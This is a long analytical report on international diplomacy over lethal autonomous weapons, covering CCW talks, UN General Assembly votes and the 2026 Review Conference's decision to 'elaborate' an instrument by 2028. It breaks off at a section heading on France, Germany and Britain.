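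The same gap explains how the United States could accept "human command and control" in 2019 and refuse "human control" in March 2026. Command and control is the ordinary military term for how orders pass down and who is responsible for them. It does not require anyone to supervise a particular drone after launch, so both sides of the argument could agree to the principle.

### A floor or a substitute

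On a favourable reading, the principles set an agreed minimum for later talks. In 2019 the states parties told the expert group to use them, along with its earlier conclusions, as a basis for recommendations on a "normative and operational framework". Later chairs did not have to reopen the questions of whether humanitarian law applied or whether people remained responsible, though only the agreement on responsibility can be credited to the principles, because the group had already concluded in 2017 that humanitarian law applied. The principles also did not prevent the deadlock of 2021.

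Critics saw the guiding principles as a substitute for regulation. France and Germany presented the list as a political declaration, which Article 36 said would let them argue that they had fulfilled their earlier assertions. The criticism has force, because the list lacked the commitment to human control that the declaration proposed in 2018 would have contained. It is harder to show that the principles prevented a treaty. The United States and Russia had opposed negotiations before the group finished the first ten principles, and they would have had the same veto if the principles had never been written.

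The evidence favours a modest version of the view that the principles set a floor. They preserved some agreed language but did not bring opponents of a treaty closer to accepting one. Negotiating instructions from Washington and Moscow would help to test this view. They might show that officials accepted the 2026 wording on responsibility because their governments had accepted it in 2019. If the instructions instead cited the principles as a reason to refuse anything further, the critics would have the better case.

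Researchers would need other records to find out whether the principles affected armies. They could identify states that had no procedure for reviewing new weapons in 2018, see which had one by 2026, and check whether the documents that created those procedures cite the principles. They would also have to rule out other causes, such as a state joining Additional Protocol I, which requires such reviews.

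## What did the General Assembly votes and the Vienna conference achieve?

Every autumn from 2023 to 2026, more than 150 states in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons. The votes gave countries outside the CCW a say and showed how few governments opposed the majority. Neither the votes nor the conference that Austria held in Vienna in April 2024 started negotiations, although most of the world's governments attended the conference.

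### Why supporters of a treaty went to New York

A state can vote against a text in the General Assembly but cannot block it. The Assembly also has 193 members, more than 60 of which have not joined the CCW. *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* (2024), by the campaign group Article 36, points to Caribbean and Pacific states, which had shown strong interest in regulation, though many had no diplomats in Geneva or did not belong to the convention.

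Supporters also wanted to discuss issues beyond the law of armed conflict, which takes up most of the time in Geneva. In New York they could raise human rights and ethics, including the danger that a weapon's sensors or software work less reliably on some groups of people than others. Article 36 argued that anyone who takes this danger seriously has to consider banning autonomous weapons that target people. The Geneva rolling text did not explicitly address such weapons.

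Article 36 expected a minority of states to keep blocking any real restriction in Geneva, and it also wanted negotiations to move to the General Assembly or to a separate process. By Article 36's own account, most governments ranged from cautious to extremely resistant about taking talks outside the CCW. Many of them voted for the resolutions anyway, which helps explain why the texts asked for so little.

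### The regional conferences and Vienna

Several governments held regional meetings before the Vienna conference. Costa Rica hosted Latin American and Caribbean states in February 2023, and their communiqué called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument. The Caribbean Community adopted a declaration in Trinidad and Tobago that September. The Philippines hosted Asian and Pacific states in December, and Sierra Leone hosted West African states in April 2024.

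These meetings let small states work out a common position before they faced the military powers. They may also have helped build support in Geneva, where a group of African states joined the call for negotiations in March 2026. The timing fits, but those states could have had other reasons for joining.

Delegations from 144 states, more than belong to the CCW, attended the Vienna conference, "Humanity at the Crossroads", on 29 and 30 April 2024. The Red Cross, UN agencies, researchers, companies and campaigners also took part. Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, called it the "Oppenheimer moment" of his generation, after the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs.

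The conference ended with a chair's summary, which Austria wrote on its own responsibility. The summary stressed human control over the use of force and affirmed a commitment to work urgently towards an international legal instrument. Austria passed it to the UN Secretary-General, who was then collecting views for a report that the General Assembly had requested.

A chair can issue a summary without any government's agreement, so it is weak evidence of what the 144 governments wanted. Attendance showed interest, but some delegations came to argue that existing law was enough. Austria also did not follow Canada's 1996 example on landmines by inviting willing states to come back and sign a treaty.

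### The four resolutions

The First Committee votes on each resolution in October or November, and the full Assembly, or plenary, normally confirms the result in a second vote in December. All UN members can take part in both votes. The table lists votes in favour, against and abstaining, in that order.

| Year | First Committee | Plenary | States against | What the text asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
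| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali and Russia, with Niger in the committee only | A report by the Secretary-General on the views of states and others, and a place on the next year's agenda |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea and Russia | Informal consultations in New York in 2025, open to all UN members |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Six in the plenary, probably including the United States and Russia | Completion of the Geneva elements "with a view to future negotiations", and a place on the 2026 agenda |
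| 2026 | 163 in favour | No vote reported by early December | Not named in the Red Cross's account | Negotiation of an instrument, according to the Red Cross |

The 2023 committee result comes from a United Nations press release. For 2024, Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) gives the committee result and lists the states that opposed the text or abstained in the plenary. Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported the November 2025 committee vote, and the UN library's entry for the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records the 1 December plenary vote. The 2026 figure comes from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* and the Red Cross.

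Committee and plenary votes should be compared separately, because they moved in opposite directions between 2023 and 2024. Support rose from 152 to 166 in the plenary but fell from 164 to 161 in the committee, so a campaigner and an opponent could each cite an accurate trend in their favour.

Much of the change in the vote totals came from attendance. In 2023, 177 states voted in the committee and 167 in the plenary. In 2024, 177 voted in the committee and 184 in the plenary. Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada account for the five extra votes in favour in the 2024 plenary, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Support in both the committee and the plenary has been high since the first vote and has changed little.

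The 2024 abstentions are a better guide to opinion. The 15 states that abstained included China, India, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, Ukraine and five NATO members in eastern Europe (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania). Article 36 thought fear of war and a wish to keep military options open might partly explain this geographical pattern. If so, the New York track was losing some governments that had no general objection to arms control but felt threatened by Russia.

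### What the 2025 text left out

The 2024 resolution had given New York something to do. In 2025 the sponsors largely gave the work back to Geneva. The full text, in the UN General Assembly's resolution 80/57, has four operative paragraphs:

- The Assembly encourages states to hold further exchanges on the legal, technological, ethical, humanitarian and security aspects of autonomous weapons.
- It stresses the urgent need to deal with them in the context of the CCW, and asks for more states to join the convention.
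- It calls on the CCW's states parties to work towards completing the expert group's elements.
- It puts the subject on the agenda for 2026.

The resolution does not provide for new consultations in New York or set a date for negotiations. Its broader preamble affirms that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons and expresses concern about arms races and about such weapons reaching armed groups. The preamble also notes the Secretary-General's calls for a binding instrument, without endorsing them. Stop Killer Robots called the text modest and regretted that it did not launch negotiations.

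In the plenary, abstentions fell from 15 in 2024 to seven, so several of that year's abstainers must have changed their position. The sponsors' softer text, which left the work in Geneva, was probably easier for them to accept. But it did not win over the firm opponents. Votes against doubled from three to six, and votes in favour fell by two.

### The American vote

The United States voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024, even though it opposed a treaty in those years too. Requesting a report or two days of talks did not commit it to a treaty.

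By the end of 2025 the United States had changed its position at the UN. On 1 December it voted against two related resolutions in the same plenary meeting, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). One, on military uses of AI, passed by 167 votes to 5. The other, which demanded that humans keep control over nuclear command systems, passed by 118 to 9. Russia also voted against both.

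The United States probably also voted against the resolution on autonomous weapons that day, though the UN library's entry gives only the vote totals, not how each country voted. The same entry lists China and Russia among the "additional sponsors", which would be a surprising reversal for Russia after two votes against. The list is probably a clerical error, because it also includes Guatemala, Mexico, the Philippines and Venezuela, which had already sponsored the UN General Assembly's draft in October and so could hardly have joined late.

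The change of administration in January 2025 is a better explanation for the shift in the American vote than the strength of the text, because the 2025 resolution asked for less than the one before it. The change of administration also fits the harder line that American diplomats took in Geneva in 2026. The phrase "with a view to future negotiations" may still have mattered, because it pointed towards an outcome that Washington did not want.

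### Two days in New York

The consultations the Assembly ordered in 2024 took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. Stop Killer Robots had welcomed them in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) as the first talks on the subject in New York to include all states. The Assembly had provided for the "full participation" of civil society.

Supporters had wanted more than two days. According to the campaign group Article 36, a fairly small group of states, many with known plans for autonomous weapons, worked together during the 2024 committee session to prevent a more substantial programme of work under the Assembly. Article 36 presumed that these states feared the talks might produce results they could not veto. This is a guess, but it fits the position of states that wanted to keep the subject in Geneva.

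Majority voting in New York left the opponents without a veto, and they could not defeat the resolution. They still had a good deal of influence because they could bargain over its contents before the vote. Sponsors usually want the largest possible majority, so a minority can get concessions in exchange for voting in favour, abstaining or simply opposing the resolution less.

Russia's delegate told the First Committee in November 2025 that the May consultations had amounted to a limited number of states repeating well-known positions, according to an automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). Russia had opposed the resolution that created the consultations, so it had a motive to belittle them. But they lasted only two days, which left little time for anything beyond prepared statements, and they produced no draft rules.

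The votes and the conference most clearly affected who took part and what they discussed. The 2025 resolution noted the consultations "with appreciation" and called for help so that developing countries could participate effectively in talks on autonomous weapons.

### Would a second track weaken the first?

Russia made the main argument against the New York track at the start. In 2023 it told the First Committee that the resolution would undermine what states had built under the CCW, according to a UN press release reproduced in the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023).

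Part of the argument is that the Geneva talks have more expertise, because they bring together military lawyers, weapons specialists and diplomats who have followed the subject for years. A small mission in New York may have one diplomat for the whole First Committee, which adopted 63 resolutions and decisions in 2025. If states split their time between two forums, both discussions could suffer. Delegations could also use one forum as a reason to delay in the other.

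There is little sign that this happened. The New York consultations took two days in 2025, while the expert group met for ten. The group kept revising its text throughout the period, and the Assembly praised the draft without trying to rewrite it. The New York track was probably too small to drain expertise from Geneva, so it does not show what effect a larger one would have.

The other part of the argument is about keeping the military powers involved. Article 36 agreed that their participation mattered but replied that the CCW could not produce rules even for the military states that wanted them, because other states would block the result.

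The military powers stayed in the Geneva talks between 2023 and 2026. The United States, Russia, India and Türkiye were still bargaining over the expert group's text in September 2026, after three resolutions that at least one of them had opposed or declined to support. They had good reason to stay in Geneva, because they had a veto there. The New York track may have made Geneva more attractive to them. Belarus, which voted against the resolutions of 2023 and 2024, argued in November 2025 that military AI belonged in existing bodies such as the expert group.

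A treaty negotiation in New York would be a harder test, because states that tolerated two days of discussion might boycott it. Nothing that happened before December 2026 shows how many would.

### What the majority was worth

The votes made it hard to claim that states were evenly divided. Only three voted against the 2024 resolution in the plenary, and 15 abstained. Human Rights Watch could publish their names because the General Assembly recorded each government's vote, whereas opponents at the CCW can work in informal sessions.

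A vote for a resolution did not always mean support for a treaty. The United States voted for the resolutions in 2023 and 2024 but opposed a treaty. In August, Stop Killer Robots listed 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, so at least 33 of the 163 states that voted for the October resolution were not on that list. Even fewer states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva text.

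The 2026 resolution was the most demanding of the four, if the Red Cross described it correctly. A Red Cross statement quoted by Anews referred to a call by 163 states "to negotiate an instrument". The resolution thus won seven more votes in the committee than the milder 2025 text. The Red Cross's phrase doesn't specify whether the instrument would be legally binding, and that ambiguity may have helped some governments to vote for the resolution.

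The Review Conference met a few weeks later and settled on "elaborate", so the vote did not get supporters the word they wanted. Because the conference decided by consensus, supporters could use the 163 votes in New York only as an argument. The outcome might have been even weaker without the vote, but supporters were also pressing for negotiations in Geneva, and the effects of the two are hard to separate.

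The resolution gives critics a benchmark that the objectors cannot remove. In its statement at the end of the Review Conference, the Red Cross regretted the failure to agree on a "clear and immediate" negotiating mandate (ICRC, 2026). It told governments that they must find a way to deliver what 163 states had called for.

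## What became of the Secretary-General's 2026 treaty deadline?

States missed the deadline. In July 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had asked them to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. When the Seventh Review Conference ended early on 21 November 2026, they had not agreed to start negotiating one. They gave themselves two more years to work out an instrument, and they postponed deciding whether it would be legally binding.

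### A date for finishing, not for starting

Guterres set the date in *A New Agenda for Peace*, his policy brief for a planned UN summit. The brief said states should "conclude, by 2026, a legally binding instrument", as Stop Killer Robots quoted it in its response. The brief's introduction describes its proposals as recommendations, so no state had a duty to meet the date.

In October 2023 Guterres repeated the demand with Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross. In the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General*, they asked world leaders to launch treaty negotiations and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026".

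Some reports treat 2026 as the year for starting negotiations. The Associated Press reported, in a story WFTV also carried, that Guterres had set a 2026 deadline for "launching negotiations". The confusion may have begun at the UN, because the headline of UNODA's *United Nations Secretary-General and the President of the International Committee* (2023) mentions only launching negotiations "as soon as possible" and leaves out 2026. Human Rights Watch (2023) wrote that the two leaders wanted states to "negotiate a new international treaty by 2026", which could mean either starting or finishing negotiations by then.

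After the Review Conference, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, told reporters that Guterres had wanted states to negotiate and conclude the instrument by the end of 2026, according to Anews. Her statement clarified the deadline, since "by 2026" could also mean before the year began.

The two leaders wanted the two-tier treaty that the Red Cross favours. They gave weapons controlled by machine-learning algorithms as an example of unpredictable weapons, and called them "an unacceptably dangerous proposition". They also wanted people to be able to step in and switch off the weapons that remained legal. The text that the expert group adopted in September 2026 contained much less.

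### The request becomes smaller

Guterres kept to the original 2026 deadline for about two years. He repeated it in an August 2024 report (Human Rights Watch, 2024) and again, with Spoljaric, at the May 2025 consultations in New York (Human Rights Watch, 2025).

By August 2026 there was no realistic way to finish a treaty within the year, and the two leaders instead wrote in a second joint appeal that negotiations "must begin now", as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. They called the November conference "the clearest path available" for deciding to negotiate, according to Common Dreams' *'Risks Have Intensified'*. In a video message to the conference, Guterres asked delegates to "move towards negotiating" a binding instrument.

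In three years the Secretary-General had gone from requesting a finished treaty to requesting a step towards talks about one, which probably explains why journalists in November remembered 2026 as the date for starting negotiations. States missed that date too, unless "elaborate" counts as negotiating. Some states accepted the word because, to them, it did not mean negotiating.

### A conference without an agenda

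Four days before the opening, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Supporters could point to the October vote in New York, where only five states, including the United States and Russia, had opposed a call for negotiations.

The conference opened on Monday 16 November and stopped before noon. Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate, which prevented the states parties from adopting an agenda. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, ordered informal consultations. Six hours later he was still trying to resolve what he called "our current procedural impasse", according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks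 into ‘procedural impasse’*. Russia's representative promised him "full, positive and constructive support".

Russia said its complaint was with the European Union, which it accused of irresponsible behaviour, according to Infobae's *Rusia bloqueó una iniciativa de la ONU* (2026). The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*, which retells a *Guardian* story, adds that Russia accused the bloc of politicising the talks. Campaigners suspected that Russia instead wanted to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Keeping campaigners and the European Union out of the talks would have served either purpose.

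The other delegations got round Russia's veto on the agenda by carrying on in informal sessions, according to a Politico report summarised in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the observers stayed outside, so Russia largely got what it wanted on that point. A Review Conference is supposed to examine how well states are carrying out the whole convention, including its rules on mines and incendiary weapons. Nakamitsu said she was disappointed that the procedural dispute had prevented this at a time when conflicts and civilian casualties were increasing.

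### One year, two years or five

The delegations could choose from several timetables. Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. "Diplomats are very slow," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said when the effort fell short.

Much of what is known about the following days comes from *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. He describes two plans for a protocol. One had a deadline of 2028, and a clear majority backed it early in the week. The other, working paper CCW/CONF.VII/WP.7, would have allowed one year and had a dozen supporters by his count. The working paper is probably the seven states' proposal with a few more supporters.

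The United States proposed five years of discussion aimed at voluntary guidelines, according to an NPR report in KPBS's *Killer robots*. The three plans thus differed in their intended results as well as their timetables. Under the American plan, states could have only voluntary guidelines in 2031.

Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a legally binding instrument at the midpoint of the conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). If all of them belong to the convention, they make up just over three-quarters of its 128 parties. The 76 states counted in early September had made a stronger commitment, saying they were ready to negotiate, so the difference does not show that 22 governments had changed their minds.

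Opposition also extended beyond Russia and the United States. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel resisted binding rules. France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a protocol. According to The Insider, the *Guardian* listed both France and Germany among the countries that wanted only a political document. Politico's account is more specific, and the French proposal it describes would be partly binding.

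### From "negotiate a protocol" to "elaborate an instrument"

By Thursday evening, delegations had put the operative parts of the majority's proposal in square brackets, which usually mark wording not yet agreed. Over the next 36 hours they replaced nearly all of it. The table shows the changes as Løvold reports them.

| Time | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol by 2028 |
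| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol", or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing humanitarian law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | First a plain "protocol", then an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
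| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | "An instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" |

The phrase "framework protocol" puzzled delegates because the CCW is already a framework convention with protocols beneath it. The surrounding language mattered more, because a text that only "codifies" the law collects existing duties in one place and adds no new ones. That was the outcome Russia could most easily accept.

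The majority first gave up "the presumption of a protocol", and with it any assurance in the text that the result would be legally binding. Unlike a protocol, an "instrument" can be anything from a treaty to a list of suggestions. The supporters of a treaty kept the verb "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions, and they hoped Russia would accept this compromise.

Russia refused both, according to Løvold. The two o'clock text would have allowed a purely voluntary document, so by then the dispute was no longer about a treaty. Løvold also reports, as hearsay from delegates in the corridors, that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. If that is true, no further concession on content could have persuaded Russia to accept the word, and the majority had given up legal force for very little.

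### How far other accounts support Løvold

Løvold wanted a treaty and was angry at the result, so his account needs checking. But the bargaining took place in private, and there is no public transcript to compare his account with.

Thöni, the president of the conference, confirmed to reporters that some delegations had objected to "negotiate" and that the participants had settled on another verb, according to a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS that Yeni Safak relayed. He did not name the delegations. Yeni Safak gives the replacement as "develop", probably because RTS broadcasts in French, where *élaborer* means to draw up or work out. UN English uses "elaborate" in much the same sense, not to mean adding detail to something that already exists.

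Politico's reporting supports Løvold's account of the concessions. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Brazil, Ireland, Belgium and Austria had softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The timing also fits, since NPR reports that the negotiators came out with a deal at half past four, an hour after Løvold's last version appeared on the screen. Politico, too, reports that Russia was able to block formal negotiations all week.

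Løvold's treatment of the United States is less well supported. The headline blames Washington and Moscow equally, and he writes that both governments got what they had sought. But in his account of the last hours, only Russia refuses to move. The United States had proposed five years and optional guidelines, and it made a small concession by accepting two years with the question of legal force left open. Løvold also leaves out Britain, Japan and the other governments that resisted binding rules, which oversimplifies what happened.

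Løvold is the only source for the intermediate versions of the text, such as the "presumption of a protocol", but they fit everything else known about the night.

### What the expert group must do by 2028

The conference sent the work back to the expert group. Anews reports that during 2027 and 2028 the group is to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The group is to report in 2028. Politico says the instrument will come under international humanitarian law. This seems to leave little room for the human rights and ethical questions that many states raised in New York.

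In December 2021 the states parties told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the mandate reproduced by GGE on LAWS. The 2023 mandate asked it to "formulate" elements of an instrument. The group now has to produce the complete text of an instrument, which neither earlier mandate required.

The mandate leaves most of the difficult matters open:

- **Legal force.** The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. The group will recommend an answer, and a later CCW meeting has to act on the recommendation.
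- **Bans.** The reference to prohibitions and restrictions disappeared at half past three. Thöni nevertheless said that the talks would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can only regulate. A delegation that dislikes bans can reply that the mandate does not ask for any.
- **The end point.** The group could use its two years, fail to agree and ask for more time, as it did in effect when it missed its preferred date of 2025.

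A state that opposes a protocol will have two chances to block it, in the expert group in 2028 and again when the states parties meet to adopt it.

### Achievement or "nothing burger"

Nakamitsu and Thöni both called the outcome a "significant achievement". Thöni said that after more than ten years of discussion, the CCW had agreed to "launch the elaboration" of an international instrument. Nakamitsu acknowledged that one could call the glass half full or half empty, given what Guterres had wanted, but said that the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open". She asked governments to begin work the following Monday and to make the instrument as strong as possible. Some negotiators told NPR that the deal was better than nothing and proved that UN disarmament talks could still function.

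The Red Cross had asked for binding rules within a year and regretted the decision. "While an opportunity has been missed, the imperative to act remains," it said.

Campaigners were harsher. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, said states were putting the problem off for two more years. Another campaigner told NPR the deal was a "nothing burger". Max Tegmark, the MIT researcher who founded the Future of Life Institute, said states had decided it was enough "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

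Tegmark overstates the case a little, because the group's mandate now requires it to write an instrument, not just talk. It is harder to answer Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch, who said the agreement failed to set out the steps needed to adopt new rules. Officials can say with some justification that they have kept the process alive, but any state can still block the decision to turn a 2028 draft into law.

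### Did the date help?

At first sight, the deadline appears to have helped. In November 2023, a month after the joint appeal, the states parties gave the expert group a mandate that ran to the end of 2026. It was the group's first three-year mandate, and it allowed delegates to concentrate their efforts, according to the Dutch disarmament ambassador's statement in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The rolling text and the growth in support for negotiations both followed.

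But the conference schedule explains most of this without any influence from Guterres. The next Review Conference was due in 2026 anyway, and any mandate meant to lead to a decision there would naturally have ended then. SIPRI (2025), written fourteen months before the conference, called the end of 2026 a "critical juncture", citing the expiring mandate, the Review Conference and developments in the General Assembly and elsewhere. Guterres may have chosen the year because he saw the same opportunity.

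The 2023 mandate also made the original deadline almost impossible to meet in Geneva, because it gave the group until the end of 2026 just to list the elements of an instrument. The states parties did ask the group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, which would have left a year for negotiation, but only if no state objected to starting. Human Rights Watch said in August 2024 that states needed to open negotiations in a new forum to meet the deadline. Austria had not used its Vienna conference that April to start such a process.

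The expert group's mandate was about to expire, which put most of the pressure at the end on the states that wanted a treaty. If the conference broke up without a decision, they risked losing the only forum in which the United States, Russia and China had been discussing one. Governments that wanted no new rules could accept that outcome. The supporters therefore had more to lose than Russia did, and as the night went on they made nearly all the concessions. The Brazilian diplomat was describing this position in the remark about leaving empty-handed.

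A deadline puts pressure on an opponent only if missing it leads to something the opponent dislikes. Guterres could not impose such a consequence, because he controls no votes in the CCW and leaves office at the end of 2026. The 98 states could have, for example by announcing beforehand that they would negotiate elsewhere if the conference failed. Such a threat would have carried risks, but without one Russia could wait for the deadline to pass.

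The deadline was useful in one respect, because it gave the public a simple way to judge the talks. The CCW had extended the expert group's mandate several times before, and few people would have noticed another extension. But because Guterres had named a year, news organisations around the world reported the extension as a failure.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter of September 2025, also proposed a 2026 deadline, but for rules on AI in general. It asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of that year on what AI systems must never do and what people must never use them for. Guterres and Spoljaric had used similar language two years earlier, when they wrote that "clear international red lines" on autonomous weapons would benefit all states.

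No such agreement is known to exist as of early December 2026, and with a few weeks left, the deadline will almost certainly pass without one.

The call for AI red lines had a weaker starting position than the Geneva talks in nearly every respect. Guterres allowed about three and a half years, and the letter allowed fifteen months. The Geneva delegates had an expert group, a chair with a draft, a settled membership and a scheduled conference at which governments had to decide something. No equivalent body had the job of drafting AI red lines, so no government would have to refuse them in front of others at a meeting.

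The letter also called for the red lines to be operational and to have "robust enforcement mechanisms", which a political declaration alone would not provide. Governments would have to decide who checks whether companies respect the limits and what happens to those that do not, and an open letter with a deadline cannot make them take up those questions.

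## Did the consensus rule cause the stall?

The consensus rule allowed a few governments to stop a protocol on autonomous weapons, but it doesn't explain why they wanted to. Under the same rule, states parties banned blinding lasers in 1995 and agreed in 2003 on duties to clear unexploded munitions. The talks on autonomous weapons differed because several governments with a veto wanted the weapons.

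### What the rules require

The CCW's rules of procedure do not expressly give any state a veto. Rule 34, in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), requires only that the conference take decisions "in accordance with Article 8 of the Convention". The president of the 2001 Review Conference, Australian ambassador Les Luck, affirmed that in practice the parties had proceeded by consensus and taken no decisions by vote, according to the United Nations' *Final Document* (2001).

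The current rules date from 2016. They appear to keep the structure of the 2006 draft, because diplomats in September 2026 cited a chapter on observers and a rule on replies by the numbers used in that draft. Under the draft, a conference can amend or suspend its rules only by "a decision of the Conference". If every decision needs consensus, one objector can also block a switch to majority voting.

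Chairs usually ask for objections rather than agreement. In the United Nations transcript of the September preparatory meeting, the chair proposes a decision, sees no objection and declares it adopted. States had approved Julien Thöni as president-designate in June by a written "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless someone objects before a deadline. Indifferent governments therefore count as supporters, so a text can reach consensus even when few delegations like it.

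### How a veto works before any vote

A government rarely has to reject a finished text, because it can weaken or delay one earlier. Every meeting begins by confirming its rules and adopting an agenda, and both steps need consensus. Acheson (2022), in *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 11*, wrote that Russia used these steps in November 2022 to override the priorities of most other states, and that the CCW was becoming "a one-state forum". A year later, Russia's objection to observers forced the whole annual meeting into informal session, with the outcome negotiated behind closed doors (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*). The same thing happened in November 2024, when Russia would confirm the rules only with limits on observers, according to Varella (2024), in *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*.

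Russia has an arguable point about the rules, because the 2006 draft lets campaign groups attend public meetings but speak only if the presiding officer invites them and the meeting approves. In September 2026 Russia accepted the rules for the preparatory meeting on condition that these groups kept to their specialities and did not accuse any state. It warned that the decision to confirm the rules would otherwise be "null and void". This meant Russia could reopen the decision halfway through the meeting if a campaigner criticised Russia.

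Some meetings produced a result despite these disputes. The 2023 meeting, which was informal throughout, gave the expert group its three-year mandate. But informal sessions leave less of a public record, so outsiders find it harder to hold a government to account for what it blocks.

Drafting gives an objector another advantage. A delegation that dislikes a word can ask for square brackets around it, and the supporters then have to find a substitute while the objector waits. Large delegations can also propose changes faster than others can study them. On the last day of the September session, the United States and Russia each had about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as other countries. Smaller delegations could not keep up with the amendments, according to the *Washington Post*'s sources, as relayed by RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* (2026). A small state also had a veto, but could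 use it only by blocking the entire report over wording it had barely had time to read.

A diplomat can also refuse by saying that no instructions have arrived from home, as the Russian delegation reportedly did in November. The diplomat then doesn't have to defend a reason for refusing, and other delegations cannot argue with the ministry because it is not at the talks.

Some concessions come before anyone formally objects. Supporters who know that a single refusal can block agreement may leave out provisions they expect to lose. The objectors then have more influence than the public record shows, because they never have to oppose those provisions openly.

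### An illustration with 128 states

The following figures are an illustration, not an estimate of what any government will do. Suppose that each of the 128 states parties has a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text and decides independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept is 0.99 multiplied by itself 128 times:

0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28, or 28 per cent.

Now suppose that 123 states are certain to accept and that five pivotal states are each as likely to accept as to refuse. The chance of consensus falls to about 3 per cent:

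0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03.

A simple majority would be practically certain in the first case and guaranteed in the second.

Governments do not decide independently. Allies consult one another, and a state that would refuse alongside others may give way if it is the only one still refusing. If the five pivotal states always made the same choice, the chance of consensus would be 50 per cent. One state's agreement can also make another's less likely, because a deletion that satisfies the first may make the text unacceptable to the second. The probabilities change as negotiators revise the text to win over doubters.

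The example still shows why growing support made so little difference. Once 123 states are certain to accept, the outcome depends only on the remaining five. In 2026 the number of states ready to negotiate on the Geneva text rose from just over 40 to 76, but Russia and the United States were not among them. The surest way to improve the odds of agreement was to change the text to suit the least willing states. The Associated Press reported, in a story published by WFTV, that any deal was likely to rest on the lowest common denominator.

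### What the main military powers said

The United States has preferred non-binding rules under both the Biden and Trump administrations. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that in December 2021 the US delegation said a non-binding text would help to clarify what international law requires and promote standards of responsible behaviour. Haber24's *BM Müzakereleri 'Katil Robotlar' Üzerine Müzakereleri Başlatmakta Başarısız Oldu* reports that the delegation also pointed to benefits of the weapons, including precision. In November 2026 the United States again favoured a non-binding approach, proposing five years of work on guidelines. Its political message had become harsher by then. In September President Trump had told the General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist" scheme to control AI, though he was not speaking specifically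 about weapons.

Russia's legal argument has changed little. Its foreign ministry told the newspaper *Kommersant* in 2018 that existing international rules were sufficient, according to Meduza's *Сторонники запрета боевых роботов не получили поддержки в ООН* (2018), and Russian diplomats made much the same case in 2026. Although Russia opposed binding law in 2018, it was ready to accept a Franco-German political declaration on the key role of humans in using these weapons.

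Israel also declined to support a ban in 2018 and opposed binding rules in 2026. Its diplomats have argued in Geneva that autonomy could make attacks more precise and help armies obey the law. India's delegates have called a binding treaty premature. Nezavisne's *Diplomate u Ženevi bez dogovora o ograničenju robota ubica* reported that sources told Reuters in 2021 that India, like Russia and the United States, doubted the need for one. India later voted against the 2023 General Assembly resolution and supported guidelines in September 2026.

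China's position is more ambiguous. In an April 2018 working paper, it described the weapons of concern as lethal, free of human control throughout a task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone that its operator can recall would not fit that description, so China could support a ban on such weapons with little effect on its own forces. It abstained on the General Assembly resolution in 2024, and according to accounts of the final sessions in 2026, the main objectors were Russia and the United States, not China.

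### France, Germany and Britain

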